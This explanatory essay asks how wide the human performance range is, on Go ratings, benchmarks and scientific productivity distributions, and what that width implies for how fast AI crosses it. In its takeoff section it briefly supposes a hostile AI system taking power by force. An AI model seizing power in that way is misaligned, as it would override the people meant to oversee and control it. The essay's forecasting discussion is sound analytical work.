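# How Wide Is the Human Performance Range, and What Does It Imply for AI Takeoff Speed?

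## What is the human performance range, and why would its width matter for takeoff?

The human performance range is the span of performance on a task from a typical person to the best person. AI forecasters are interested in it because machines have often taken time to cross it. A program first plays a game or writes code about as well as an ordinary practitioner, and some time later does so better than anyone. If an AI does a job as well as a typical professional today, people planning for it would want to know whether it will match the best professional next year or in twenty years. Forecasters disagree about the answer, partly over facts and partly because they measure different things.

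Even the starting point, an AI as good as a typical professional, is hard to identify, because it depends on the task and the professionals chosen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marking the results by the standards it applies to people. The leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November 2026, Hong gave such tasks to six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capability, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Yet models now beat people on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. Hong and colleagues give three reasons for the mismatch: designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI instead of human workers,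 they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

### Comparison groups

The human performance range runs from the median member of a given group to its best member. The group may be everyone, people with some training, working professionals, or only the top few.

The board game Go is a convenient example because its players have numerical ratings. Under the Elo system, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for each one lost. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how fast AI might advance, uses figures from 2022 that put the best player in the world at about 3,800 points, the bottom of the professional range at 2,700 and an advanced amateur at 2,400. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the best player. The width of the human range therefore depends on which player marks the bottom: it is 2,800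 points from the intermediate amateur, 1,400 from the advanced amateur and 1,100 from the weakest professional. If the group includes everyone, the median person has no meaningful rating, because most people cannot play Go.

*The range of human intelligence*, a page by the research project AI Impacts, points out that people skilled enough to work in a field are mostly above average at it already. Figures from within a profession therefore understate the spread of ability in the general population.

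Tests of language models raise the same difficulty. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* sorts published human scores into four tiers: average humans (mostly crowd workers), skilled generalists (educated people from outside the subject), domain experts and top performers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, people who held or were pursuing doctorates in other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Two samples of specialists scored 70% and 81%. An AI that scored 60% would be far above a highly educated outsider but still below a typical specialist. Some tiers are based on very few people. On the hardest problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the skilled generalist score comes from one doctoral student in computer science (40%), and the top performer score comes from one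 three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad (90%).

The range also describes performance on a particular task, not the overall ability of a person or machine. The lab's later *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scales instead of one. It finds that the best models score above every human tier on tests of scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a jagged profile.

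### Four scales

With the task and the group settled, one still has to choose a unit, and there are four in common use.

Output is what a person produces, such as papers, working programs, sales or metres per second. How much people differ depends on what is measured. According to AI Impacts, people's heights commonly differ by a factor of about 1.5, the best sprinters run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and the top researchers in a laboratory are often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

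Rank measures a person's position among other people. Statisticians often express it in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. A sprinter and a scientist may both rank one in a thousand, even if the sprinter runs at twice the ordinary speed and the scientist produces ten times the ordinary output.

Development effort is the extra work and resources needed to go from a machine that matches the median person to one that matches the best. AI Impacts distinguishes this from performance and is especially interested in it because it affects how soon the better machine arrives.

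The last scale is calendar time. On this scale, the width of the human range is called the crossing time, which is the time between the first AI that matches the median of a stated group and the first that matches its best member. Recorded times start from slightly different points, and they vary a great deal. According to AI Impacts (2020), machines took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts, but only three years to go from untrained to trained human level at ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories.

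A range can be wide on one of these scales and narrow on another. Taken literally, the Elo formula gives a Go champion odds of ten million to one against an intermediate amateur, but Davidson estimates that a Go program could cover the same distance with four to nine doublings of its training compute. Conversely, two drivers with different accident rates may look alike on an ordinary day, but the developers of a self-driving car may need years to get from the worse rate to the better one. Some of the disagreement over whether the range is "narrow", including over Eliezer Yudkowsky's chart that places Einstein just beyond the village idiot, comes from people switching between these scales without saying so.

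### Normal, lognormal and power-law distributions

The relationship between rank and output depends on the shape of the distribution, that is, how many people there are at each level of output. Three shapes come up often.

A normal distribution is the bell curve. It tends to arise when many small influences add together, as they do for height, and it makes extreme values very rare. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell curve. This often happens when influences multiply, as they may when a scientist's output depends on skill at choosing problems, running experiments and writing them up. In a power law, the share of cases above a value *x* falls as a fixed power of *x*. If the power is two, for instance, doubling the threshold cuts the number of people above it to a quarter, however high the threshold already is. Power laws and lognormal distributions with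 a large spread are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution and a few people can account for a large share of the total.

Consider three invented professions, in each of which the median member produces one unit a year.

| Distribution of output | The person at one in 10 | At one in 100 | At one in 1,000 | Share of all output from the top 1% |
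|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with an SD of 0.15 units | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4% |
| Lognormal, where each SD doubles output | 2.4 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Power law, with a power of two | 2.2 | 7.1 | 22 | 10% |

Each column compares people of the same rank. At one in ten, the lognormal and power-law professions are so similar that you could hardly distinguish them by surveying a few dozen people. At rarer ranks the difference grows, and the size of the group begins to matter too, since the best of 10,000 people is rarer than the best of 1,000. Going from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises the figure from 1.5 to about 1.6 in the normal profession, from 8.5 to 13 in the lognormal one, and from 22 to 71 in the power-law one.

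The table describes only people. To work out how long a machine would take to get from 1 to 22, we would also need to know how much development effort each step up in a machine's output requires.

### From width to crossing time

Where the width of the range in development effort is known, the crossing time follows from simple division:

crossing time = width of the range in development effort ÷ rate of progress

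The usual unit of effort is effective compute. Training a modern AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, and developers get better systems both by using more operations and by finding algorithms that get more out of each one. Effective compute counts both kinds of progress together. Davidson expresses it as the number of operations that would have been necessary to train the same system with the algorithms of 2020, and obtains it by multiplying three quantities:

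effective compute = money spent on training × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020

The distance between two systems is then a ratio, which forecasters state in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. In Davidson's worked example, a weaker AI requires 10^30 operations and a stronger one 10^36, a gap of six OOMs. Spending grows by 30% a year, operations per dollar by 40% and algorithmic efficiency by 40%. These are continuous growth rates, so they add up to 110% a year. Effective compute therefore triples annually, a gain of about half an OOM. At that rate, closing the six-OOM gap takes about 13 years.

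The same division works for a single task. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by roughly 300 to 700 points. From this, Davidson estimates that the range from intermediate amateur to world champion spans one to three OOMs, and the range from just below professional level to champion spans half an OOM to one and a half. At the pace of the worked example, the wider range would take about two to six years to cross, and the narrower range one to three years. The rates date from 2022 and are only illustrative. If effective compute grew twice as fast, each crossing would take half as long.

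This is hard to apply to real jobs for two reasons. First, the rate may change during the crossing. From *Bio Anchors*, an older forecast by Ajeya Cotra, Davidson derives a pace that starts at 0.36 OOMs a year and drops to 0.26 once spending on a training run reaches 1% of American GDP. A gap of four OOMs takes 11 years at the first pace and 15 at the second. AI that helps with AI research would instead shorten the later part of the crossing. Second, the width is much less certain for a job than for a game. A job consists of many tasks, some of which suit machines far better than others, so an AI that matches the best professional at most of them may still fail at the rest. Davidson therefore regards the width for Go as an underestimate. His best guess is that about four OOMs separate AI that can readily perform 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, from AI that can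 perform practically all of them. He would not be surprised by one OOM or by eight, which makes the crossing time correspondingly uncertain.

### Takeoff

Takeoff speed is, loosely, how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. Writers often conflate two intervals within this period. The first, the crossing time, is how long AI takes to go from the level of the median human to that of the best human. The second is how long it then takes to reach superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any person's. A wide human range lengthens the first interval but doesn't directly affect the second, which depends on what lies above the best human and on how fast research is moving by then.

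In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from a machine of human level to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he held that the rate of change in intelligence equals "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). Bostrom expected the effort to rise steeply after human level, first because success would attract investment and later because the AI would do much of the work itself. However, "human level" is somewhat ambiguous in his definition. If it means the median human, takeoff includes the whole human range, so evidence that machines need years to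 cross that range counts against a takeoff of minutes to days. The same evidence is nearly irrelevant if "human level" means the best human.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) presents this definition alongside Bostrom's. AI Impacts looked for earlier cases in which growth broke this pattern and found two apparent ones, both before 3,000 BC. The earlier one coincides with the beginnings of agriculture.

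Christiano's definition doesn't refer to any level of intelligence, so the same future can be a slow takeoff by his definition and a fast one by Bostrom's. If the economy doubles in four years and then again in one, takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, even if AI systems went from human level to superintelligence in a few months. Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff, and notes that either may be faster than the other. Regulation might delay the use of very capable AI for decades. It might also keep AI out of the economy until a hostile system takes power by force, in which case the impact would come all at once.

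Some forecasters distinguish these intervals. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson forecasts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, then at most another year until AI is significantly superhuman. A commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* focuses on the interval between AI that triples research labour and AI that makes the top human scientists obsolete without being much smarter than they are. Clearer terms would not resolve all the disagreement about forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, attributes much of the apparent disagreement among forecasts of human-level AI to differing definitions and targets, but finds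 that people who share the definitions and the data still often reach very different conclusions.

The first interval matters for safety because AI at the level of an ordinary researcher is capable enough to be useful and to show how such systems go wrong, while the best human experts can still do things that it cannot. Davidson argues that research on systems that resemble the later, dangerous ones without being dangerous themselves is likely to be especially valuable. A short interval leaves less time for this research, for clear warnings to appear, and for the technology to spread beyond the leading company or country. On the other hand, if the amount of effective compute needed for full human-level AI is fixed, a faster takeoff means that such AI arrives later, because the weaker systems before it will have done less to speed up research.

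## Does the likeness of human brains show that the range is narrow?

The best-known argument for a narrow human range starts from anatomy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made it in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that we picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because we deal only with other people in daily life. Yudkowsky drew a longer line and put the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the last two side by side. The rest of the line is for minds greater than any human one.

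His range starts near the bottom of ordinary human ability, not at the median. If it is narrow, the range from the median person to the best must be narrower still.

### From similar brains to a fast crossing

The essay gives no crossing time. Anyone who concludes from the chart that AI will cross the human range quickly needs four premises:

1. Mice, people and machines all have a place on a single scale of intelligence.
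2. Human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky compares any genetic differences between them to "engine tweaks". The difference in design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far greater.
3. Similar designs take similar effort to build, so a machine that matches the village idiot needs little more work to match Einstein.
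4. AI developers keep up roughly the same pace as their systems approach and pass human level.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who once found this argument very convincing, illustrated it with dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

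In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gradually passes the intelligence of a mouse and then a chimpanzee. People still think it is dumb because it can't speak fluently or write scientific papers. Then it crosses the "tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in about a month.

Nick Bostrom quoted this passage in *Superintelligence* and printed a version of the chart while discussing AI's recalcitrance, his term for how hard it is to improve. If everything below a dull human looks equally dull to us, we may overlook the progress that AI makes at those levels and so overestimate its recalcitrance. In the main text Bostrom offers this only as a possibility, and he concludes that it is difficult to predict how hard it will be to improve the algorithms of the first roughly human-level AI. He is much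 more confident in his caption to the chart, where he writes that getting a machine to the level of the village idiot will "almost certainly" be harder and take longer than getting it from there to far above any human.

Bostrom also has reasons for expecting a fast takeoff that don't depend on human brains being alike. For instance, a machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at computer speed could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A reader can therefore reject the argument from anatomy and still expect AI to pass human level quickly.

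*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes the assumption of a single scale, which it calls the linear model of intelligence. It argues that a highly capable AI may still fail at tasks that look obvious to us, and that we could infer little about its other abilities from an excellent score on an IQ test. Bostrom says in a note that he used a line only to keep the drawing simple, and that one could draw a profile of many abilities instead. But with a profile, there is no single time at which an AI crosses the human range, since it might pass the best human at arithmetic decades before it passes the median human at folding laundry.

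### Room above and time to cross

Yudkowsky's chart is mainly meant to show how far the space of possible minds extends above us. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at it and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought the right-hand side was for things like a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. He argued that human brains do science very inefficiently because evolution shaped them for hunting and arguing over the meat. Even with trillions of synapses, most of us need a pencil to multiply two three-digit numbers.

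These are good reasons to think that much greater minds are possible, but they have little bearing on the crossing time. That depends on the pace of progress and on how wide the human range is compared with the distance AI has already come. Suppose that developers take 60 years to reach the level of the village idiot and then continue at the same pace. If the human range is a hundredth as wide as the distance already covered, they will match Einstein in about seven months. If it is half as wide, they will need 30 years.

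The likeness of human brains is supposed to show that the true figure is closer to a hundredth than to a half. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog that first published the essay, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The commenter meant this as support, since it makes all the animals on the chart look close together. But a list of shared parts can't tell us how the distances compare, because it also puts Einstein close to the mouse, which is supposed to be far below him. We would need a finer measure of likeness, and some reason to think that it tracks the effort needed to build a machine.

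### Broken rocket cars

Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputed this link between likeness and effort in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She agreed that human brains are very similar, but argued that this is very little evidence about how hard it is to design a better one, because the smartest people may just have better copies of the same design.

Grace's analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that all look about the same, though some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which is not yet as fast as the slowest of them. The similarity of the cars in the yard doesn't imply that yours will soon be fast once it reaches two miles an hour. The slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which you could fix in an afternoon because the car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs. Your own car has hardly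 any of that work in it, and Grace estimates that making it fast would take something like two centuries.

In the same way, a person who does badly at a task may have a damaged copy of an excellent design, while an AI that does equally badly may be an intact copy of a poor one. Grace's extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI outperformed dead people long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon outperform living people.

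Grace offers a genetic explanation for why so many people would have slightly damaged copies. New mutations arise in every generation, and some are harmful. Natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually, so everyone carries some, and certain people carry more than others. AI Impacts says the resulting spread in ability depends on how often mutations arise, how strongly selection favours intelligence, and how much harm the average mutation does.

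A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that each child has two new harmful mutations, and that every harmful mutation a person carries reduces their expected number of children by 1%. The average number per person settles at 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200, where selection removes mutations as fast as new ones arise. The number varies by chance from person to person, with an SD of about 14, the square root of 200. If each mutation also lowers IQ by one point, mutations alone will give the population an SD of about 14 points, close to the 15 points to which IQ tests are scaled. This spread would be the same whether designing a better brain were easy or nearly impossible.

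Repairing a good design is a different job from inventing one, so the likeness of human brains doesn't show that AI will cross the human range quickly. Breakage can cause large differences in what people achieve even where improving the design would be easy, so those differences don't show that AI will cross the range slowly either.

Grace accepts that we can learn something from the variation, but how much depends on how surprised we should have been to see it. Suppose you start with even odds on whether brains like ours are easy to improve. If they are easy to improve, you are sure to find similar brains with very different abilities. If they are hard to improve, you will find this only if harmful mutations are enough to cause it, which you think is 70% likely. Seeing the variation then raises your probability that brains are easy to improve from 50% to 59%. If you had thought there was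 only a 10% chance that mutations were enough, it would have risen to 91%. Grace thinks that, without further evidence, this chance "shouldn't be very low", so the update is small. Her one exception is that the variation would be stronger evidence if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human.

People's uneven talents are a problem for some versions of this explanation. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) considers the idea that people differ because of general impairments, such as less efficient neurons or poorer connections between them. General damage should make a person worse at nearly everything, but some people are brilliant in many fields and bad at mathematics. Local damage fits this pattern better. Bostrom mentions people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise a simple tune but are normal in most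 other ways. Grace's argument doesn't require the damage to be general.

### Alexander's explanations

Grace's reply explains why an AI might not pass quickly through the human range, but not why machines had often taken decades to get from mediocre to world-class play in the cases AI Impacts had collected. Alexander found both this record and Yudkowsky's reasoning persuasive and looked for a way to reconcile them.

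He first tried to explain the differences between people by harmful mutations, but felt that these left too much unexplained. Whatever the cause, the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than that between an average person and Einstein.

Perhaps people differ so much at tasks like chess because our brains are built for other things. Alexander imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it only runs Minecraft. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, which manages a couple of operations per second. A poor chess player may be relying on a similarly clumsy workaround, while a master uses much more of the brain's real power. This would explain why some chess masters report simply seeing patterns on the board, and why a few children can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. The explanation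 doesn't fit driving, though. Our brains are built to recognise objects and steer around them, so even bad drivers should be using most of their capacity, and the human range should be small. Yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to Alexander to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Self-driving cars also suggest that an AI's overall score may hide very uneven abilities. They had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or animals running into the road. Similarly, human players could still do some things in chess better than computers long after Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Alexander accepted all this but was puzzled that the average of far above human and far below human should fall within the human range so often. One of his readers had a good answer. We only hold contests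 where both sides have a chance, so nobody tests people against computers at compiling spreadsheets or political glad-handing. If that is right, the cases studied overstate how long machines usually spend at a human level.

Finally, Alexander suggests that Yudkowsky's chart is wrong and the human range is immense. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Harmful mutations can then spread people over a huge range while leaving them all above the chimpanzee. An AI that took five years to reach chimpanzee level, and kept gaining four points a year, would take 25 years to get from the average person to Einstein.

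Alexander could find little to test this with. One candidate is the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. It rises fivefold from mouse to chimpanzee and only threefold from chimpanzee to human, but the second increase is larger in absolute terms (five units against two). Brain volume is not much better as a test. In a sample of 46 men it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450, while the smallest of these brains exceeded the largest chimpanzee brains by about 550. These figures are compatible with a wide human range, but Alexander considers brain size a very weak guide to intelligence.

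Even if Alexander is right that the human range is wide, AI could still cross it quickly. Evolution got from apes to humans quickly by its own standards. If the gain in intelligence was as large as his numbers suggest, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made bigger by adding more hydrogen.

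### Learning the same task

Many of the differences between people come from practice. Matthew Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, argues that the debate confuses the ability to learn with competence at a learned task. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen could beat Barnett while blindfolded, but Carlsen has practised for hours a day since the age of five and Barnett has hardly practised at all. Barnett expects people with the same background and motivation to learn new tasks at roughly the same rate. Like Grace, he attributes much of the remaining difference to broken parts.

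Researchers can control for practice by giving people and animals the same unfamiliar task and counting how many attempts they need to learn it. Psychologists at the University of Georgia did this with oddity problems, in which the subject sees three objects and has to pick the odd one out. In the easiest of the six versions, two objects are identical and the third differs in colour, form and size. In the hardest, only one of these properties identifies the odd object, and the other two vary without giving any clue.

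Thomas and Frost (1983), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys*, trained four monkeys on six versions of an oddity task. The monkeys needed 970 trials on average to master the easiest version. On the hardest, they averaged between 21 and 25 correct answers in 40 (guessing would give about 13). Noble and Thomas (1985), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans*, gave the same six versions to 60 students, with ten students per version. The median student needed 9.5 trials on the easiest version and 23.5 on the hardest, where three of the ten had not succeeded after 65 trials.

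These results resemble Yudkowsky's chart, with a factor of about a hundred between student and monkey and much smaller differences among the students, but the comparison is unfair to the monkeys. Noble and Thomas stopped once a student got nine out of ten right, whereas the monkeys had to get 36 out of 40 in one session and also produce an improbably long run of correct answers. The students also had spoken instructions. Nobody could finish in fewer than nine trials, and 22 of the 60 students finished in exactly nine, so the experiment can't show how far the best are ahead of the median. College students are also a select group, and the monkeys were squirrel monkeys, not chimpanzees. Thomas and Frost cite an earlier experiment on similar problems in which apes needed 530 to 640 trials and macaques 940 to 2,060.

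These results make it plausible that students are closer to one another than to monkeys in how fast they learn a simple concept, but they don't show whether the same is true of physics, which no monkey can learn.

### What genetics could settle

AI Impacts notes that we could infer more from human variation if we knew its causes. Bostrom's notes to *Superintelligence* summarize some of the evidence as of 2014. Estimates of new mutations per person ranged from about 50 to 175. Most have no noticeable effect, but many slightly harmful ones could add up to a significant loss. Common genetic variants whose effects add together explained half or less of the differences in adults' reasoning ability, and few or none of these variants seemed to have a large effect on their own.

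It would help to know how the genomes of very able people differ from those of others. If the main difference is that they carry fewer rare, harmful mutations, Grace is right about the cause, and the likeness of human brains gives us no reason to expect a fast crossing. If they instead carry recent variants that are spreading because they improve the design of the brain, evolution is finding large improvements through small changes, and AI Impacts suggests that human designers might not find such improvements too difficult either. Able people might also have much the same brain design as others but use more energy for thinking, which would suggest that a machine could also gain a lot from extra computing power.

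The second and third findings would support a fast crossing, at least for machines that work somewhat like brains. The first would remove an argument for a fast crossing but would not support a slow one.

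## How far apart are typical and top performers in science and creative work?

Researchers have collected a good deal of data on how much people differ in performance. Scientists are convenient to study because they leave a record of papers, citations and grants. Writers, musicians and film directors leave sales figures and awards. These records show very large differences between people in the same profession, but many of them mix output with outcomes. For example, a physicist's papers are output, but citations to them are an outcome because they also depend on what other physicists read and choose to cite.

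### Shockley's laboratories

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley examined how many papers people published in large government, industrial and university laboratories. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical result, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote a major share of the papers.

Shockley thought that the distribution was lognormal and suggested two possible reasons, which Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 review of the evidence on performance, describe. One is that a scientist needs several abilities at once to publish a paper, and that these abilities multiply. He listed eight:

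1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write up
5. writing adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper
8. persisting with changes to it

Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much, since 1.5 to the eighth power is 25.6. Someone who is 10% better at each would publish about twice as much.

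Few people are better at everything, though, which makes the spread smaller. If the eight abilities are unrelated, and being one SD above average at any one of them raises output by 20%, someone one SD above the median in output publishes 1.7 times as many papers as the median person, and someone at the 99th percentile publishes 3.3 times as many. If the same people were always good at all eight, one SD would multiply output by 4.3.

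Shockley also suggested that people differ slightly in how many ideas they can consider together. Five ideas can form 26 different combinations of two or more, while seven can form 120, so a person with slightly more capacity can consider many more combinations. He offered both explanations as speculation.

### The case for a power law

Psychologists who study work had long assumed that performance follows a bell curve. Some built the assumption into their data by making supervisors spread their ratings along such a curve or by dropping an employee who sold far more than everyone else. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) challenged the assumption with 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The study excluded anyone whose only score was a supervisor's rating.

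Most of these people (490,185) were researchers, spread across 54 fields. Their score was the number of articles they published in five leading journals in their field between January 2000 and June 2009, and every co-author got full credit. For the 17,750 entertainers, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted award nominations, places in critics' rankings or appearances on bestseller lists.

They fitted each sample with a normal distribution and then with a Pareto distribution, which is a power law that starts at some minimum value. To see which fitted better, they used the chi-square statistic. This sorts people into groups by score and compares the number in each group with the number that the distribution predicts:

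chi-square = sum over all groups of (actual number − predicted number)² ÷ predicted number

A power law fit the data better than a normal distribution in all 54 research fields, all 42 samples of entertainers and 31 of the 42 samples of politicians. Under a normal distribution, about 35 of the 25,006 agriculture researchers would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Five of the 3,313 Grammy nominees would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did.

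A normal distribution clearly doesn't fit these counts, but it was also a weak alternative to test against. The agriculture sample included only people with at least one article, whereas a normal distribution with the sample's mean (1.91) and SD (2.54) would put more than a third of them below one.

The power law did not fit well either. Its average chi-square across the research fields was 23,888, whereas a correct distribution should give a value roughly equal to the number of groups. The normal distribution's average was about 44 trillion. That figure is so large because the formula divides by the predicted number of people in each group. If the normal distribution predicts a trillionth of a person with 30 articles, and one such person exists, that person alone adds a trillion to chi-square.

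### Objections to the measures

Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the extreme scores may come from the kind of measure O'Boyle and Aguinis used. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before anyone can infer the distribution of job performance from it. For instance, it should reflect what workers do and combine many instances of their behaviour. A count of Grammy nominations reflects voters' choices, and it leaves out every musician who was never nominated.

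Sampling only the upper tail of a normal distribution can hide its bell shape. In *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, Marritt regards this as the key demonstration in the reply. Suppose that ability is normally distributed and only people at least two SDs above average ever publish in a leading journal. Of every 1,000 who do, 727 will be within 0.5 SD of the threshold, 214 will be 0.5 to 1 SD above it, 49 will be 1 to 1.5 SDs above it, and 10 will be higher still. A chart of this sample would start high on the left and fall steeply, like a chart of publications.

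However, this can't explain why so many researchers are far out in the tail, at least if the number of articles rises in proportion to ability. The upper tail of a bell curve thins out at least as fast as an exponential distribution, in which the number of researchers falls by the same factor with each additional article. With an average of 1.91 articles per researcher, an exponential distribution would give agriculture about 32 researchers with ten or more, not 460.

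Beck and his co-authors also gave examples of measures without heavy-tailed distributions, such as call-centre workers' average time per call and professional basketball players' points per minute on court. In research, the number of publications was approximately normally distributed among untenured industrial psychologists at research-oriented departments. This is a narrow group, since such departments tend to dismiss people who publish little. Beck and his co-authors concluded that large departures from normality "are in many cases an artifact of measurement".

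Part of the disagreement is about what to count as performance. Points per minute doesn't reflect the extra minutes that coaches give good players, which matter if you want to know how much each player contributes over a season. Daniel and Todd think the right measure depends on the question, and they have doubts about the statistics on both sides. Beck and his co-authors mostly tested the normal distribution against an exponential one, because their software failed to fit a power law to several of the samples. An exponential distribution is not heavy-tailed by the usual mathematical definition, so this didn't test the claim they were disputing.

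### Comparisons with more than two candidates

Aguinis later helped test the power law much more rigorously. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared seven distributions on 229 samples, most of them from the 2012 study. They tested every pair of distributions against each other on each sample, and declared an outright winner if only one distribution was unbeaten.

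In 59% of the samples there was no outright winner. Joo and colleagues then broke ties by two rules. If one distribution was a special case of another, they chose the one with fewer adjustable numbers. If that didn't settle the matter, they chose a distribution that can take fewer shapes over a more flexible one. After these rules, the results were:

| Distribution | Samples won |
|---|---|
| Power law with an exponential cutoff | 113 |
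| Exponential | 58 |
| Lognormal | 13 |
| Normal | 11 |
| Weibull (a flexible family of shapes) | 8 |
| Pure power law | 5 |
| Poisson (often used for counts of events) | 0 |
| Undecided | 21 |

A power law with an exponential cutoff looks like a power law at lower values, but its extreme values are much rarer than under a pure power law. Joo and colleagues think this shape arises when some people steadily produce more than others and the most productive eventually run into limits, such as the hours in a day.

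The pure power law, which had beaten the bell curve nearly everywhere, came first in only five samples. The lognormal's poor showing is less convincing. Joo and colleagues class it as a flexible distribution, so when neither it nor a power law with a cutoff beats the other, the lognormal loses the tie. This happened in agriculture. Thirteen of the 54 research fields had an outright winner, and the lognormal won nine of them, including mathematics, genetics and statistics.

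Joo and colleagues defend their rules with a simulation, in which the rules identified the right distribution 91% of the time with the last rule and 58% without it. But the accuracy of a rule that favours certain distributions depends on how common those distributions are in real data, which is what Joo and colleagues were trying to find out.

Other researchers have also had difficulty telling these shapes apart. In 2009, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman re-examined 24 data sets that earlier authors had described as following power laws. According to Daniel and Todd, the three researchers could rule out a power law in seven of the data sets, and in 16 of the other 17, another distribution fitted about as well.

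Data on research grants also support a lognormal distribution. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) covers 524 biologists funded by the National Institutes of Health and 1,323 computer scientists funded by the National Science Foundation, all with at least two awards between 1996 and 2016. The median biologist had 16 awards and the most successful had 213, about 13 times as many. For computer scientists the figures were 8 and 79. The paper also covers German fighter pilots of the Second World War, American Olympic swimmers and French Olympic fencers.

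They fitted the upper part of each distribution with a lognormal, a power law and a geometric distribution, the whole-number version of the exponential. The lognormal fit best in all five groups, and the power law failed their test of fit in all five. Their method somewhat favored the lognormal, because they chose how much of each tail to examine by finding the largest portion that a lognormal could fit. They also had no data on applications, so they couldn't distinguish scientists who win more often from those who apply more often.

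The best-fitting distribution was sometimes different for shorter periods. For biologists whose first awards came between 1996 and 2000, the geometric distribution fit slightly better. The budget of the National Institutes of Health doubled around that time, and Zhukov and colleagues think that easier funding made success less dependent on skill. The power law fit best for American swimmers from 1980 to 2016, a period that includes Michael Phelps's career.

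### Degrees of heaviness

Even if everyone agreed that performance is lognormal, we still wouldn't know how far apart people are. A lognormal distribution has a parameter σ (sigma), the SD of the natural logarithm of output, and one SD multiplies output by *e* to the power σ. The share of all output that comes from the top 1% of people is

top 1% share = Φ(σ − 2.33)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

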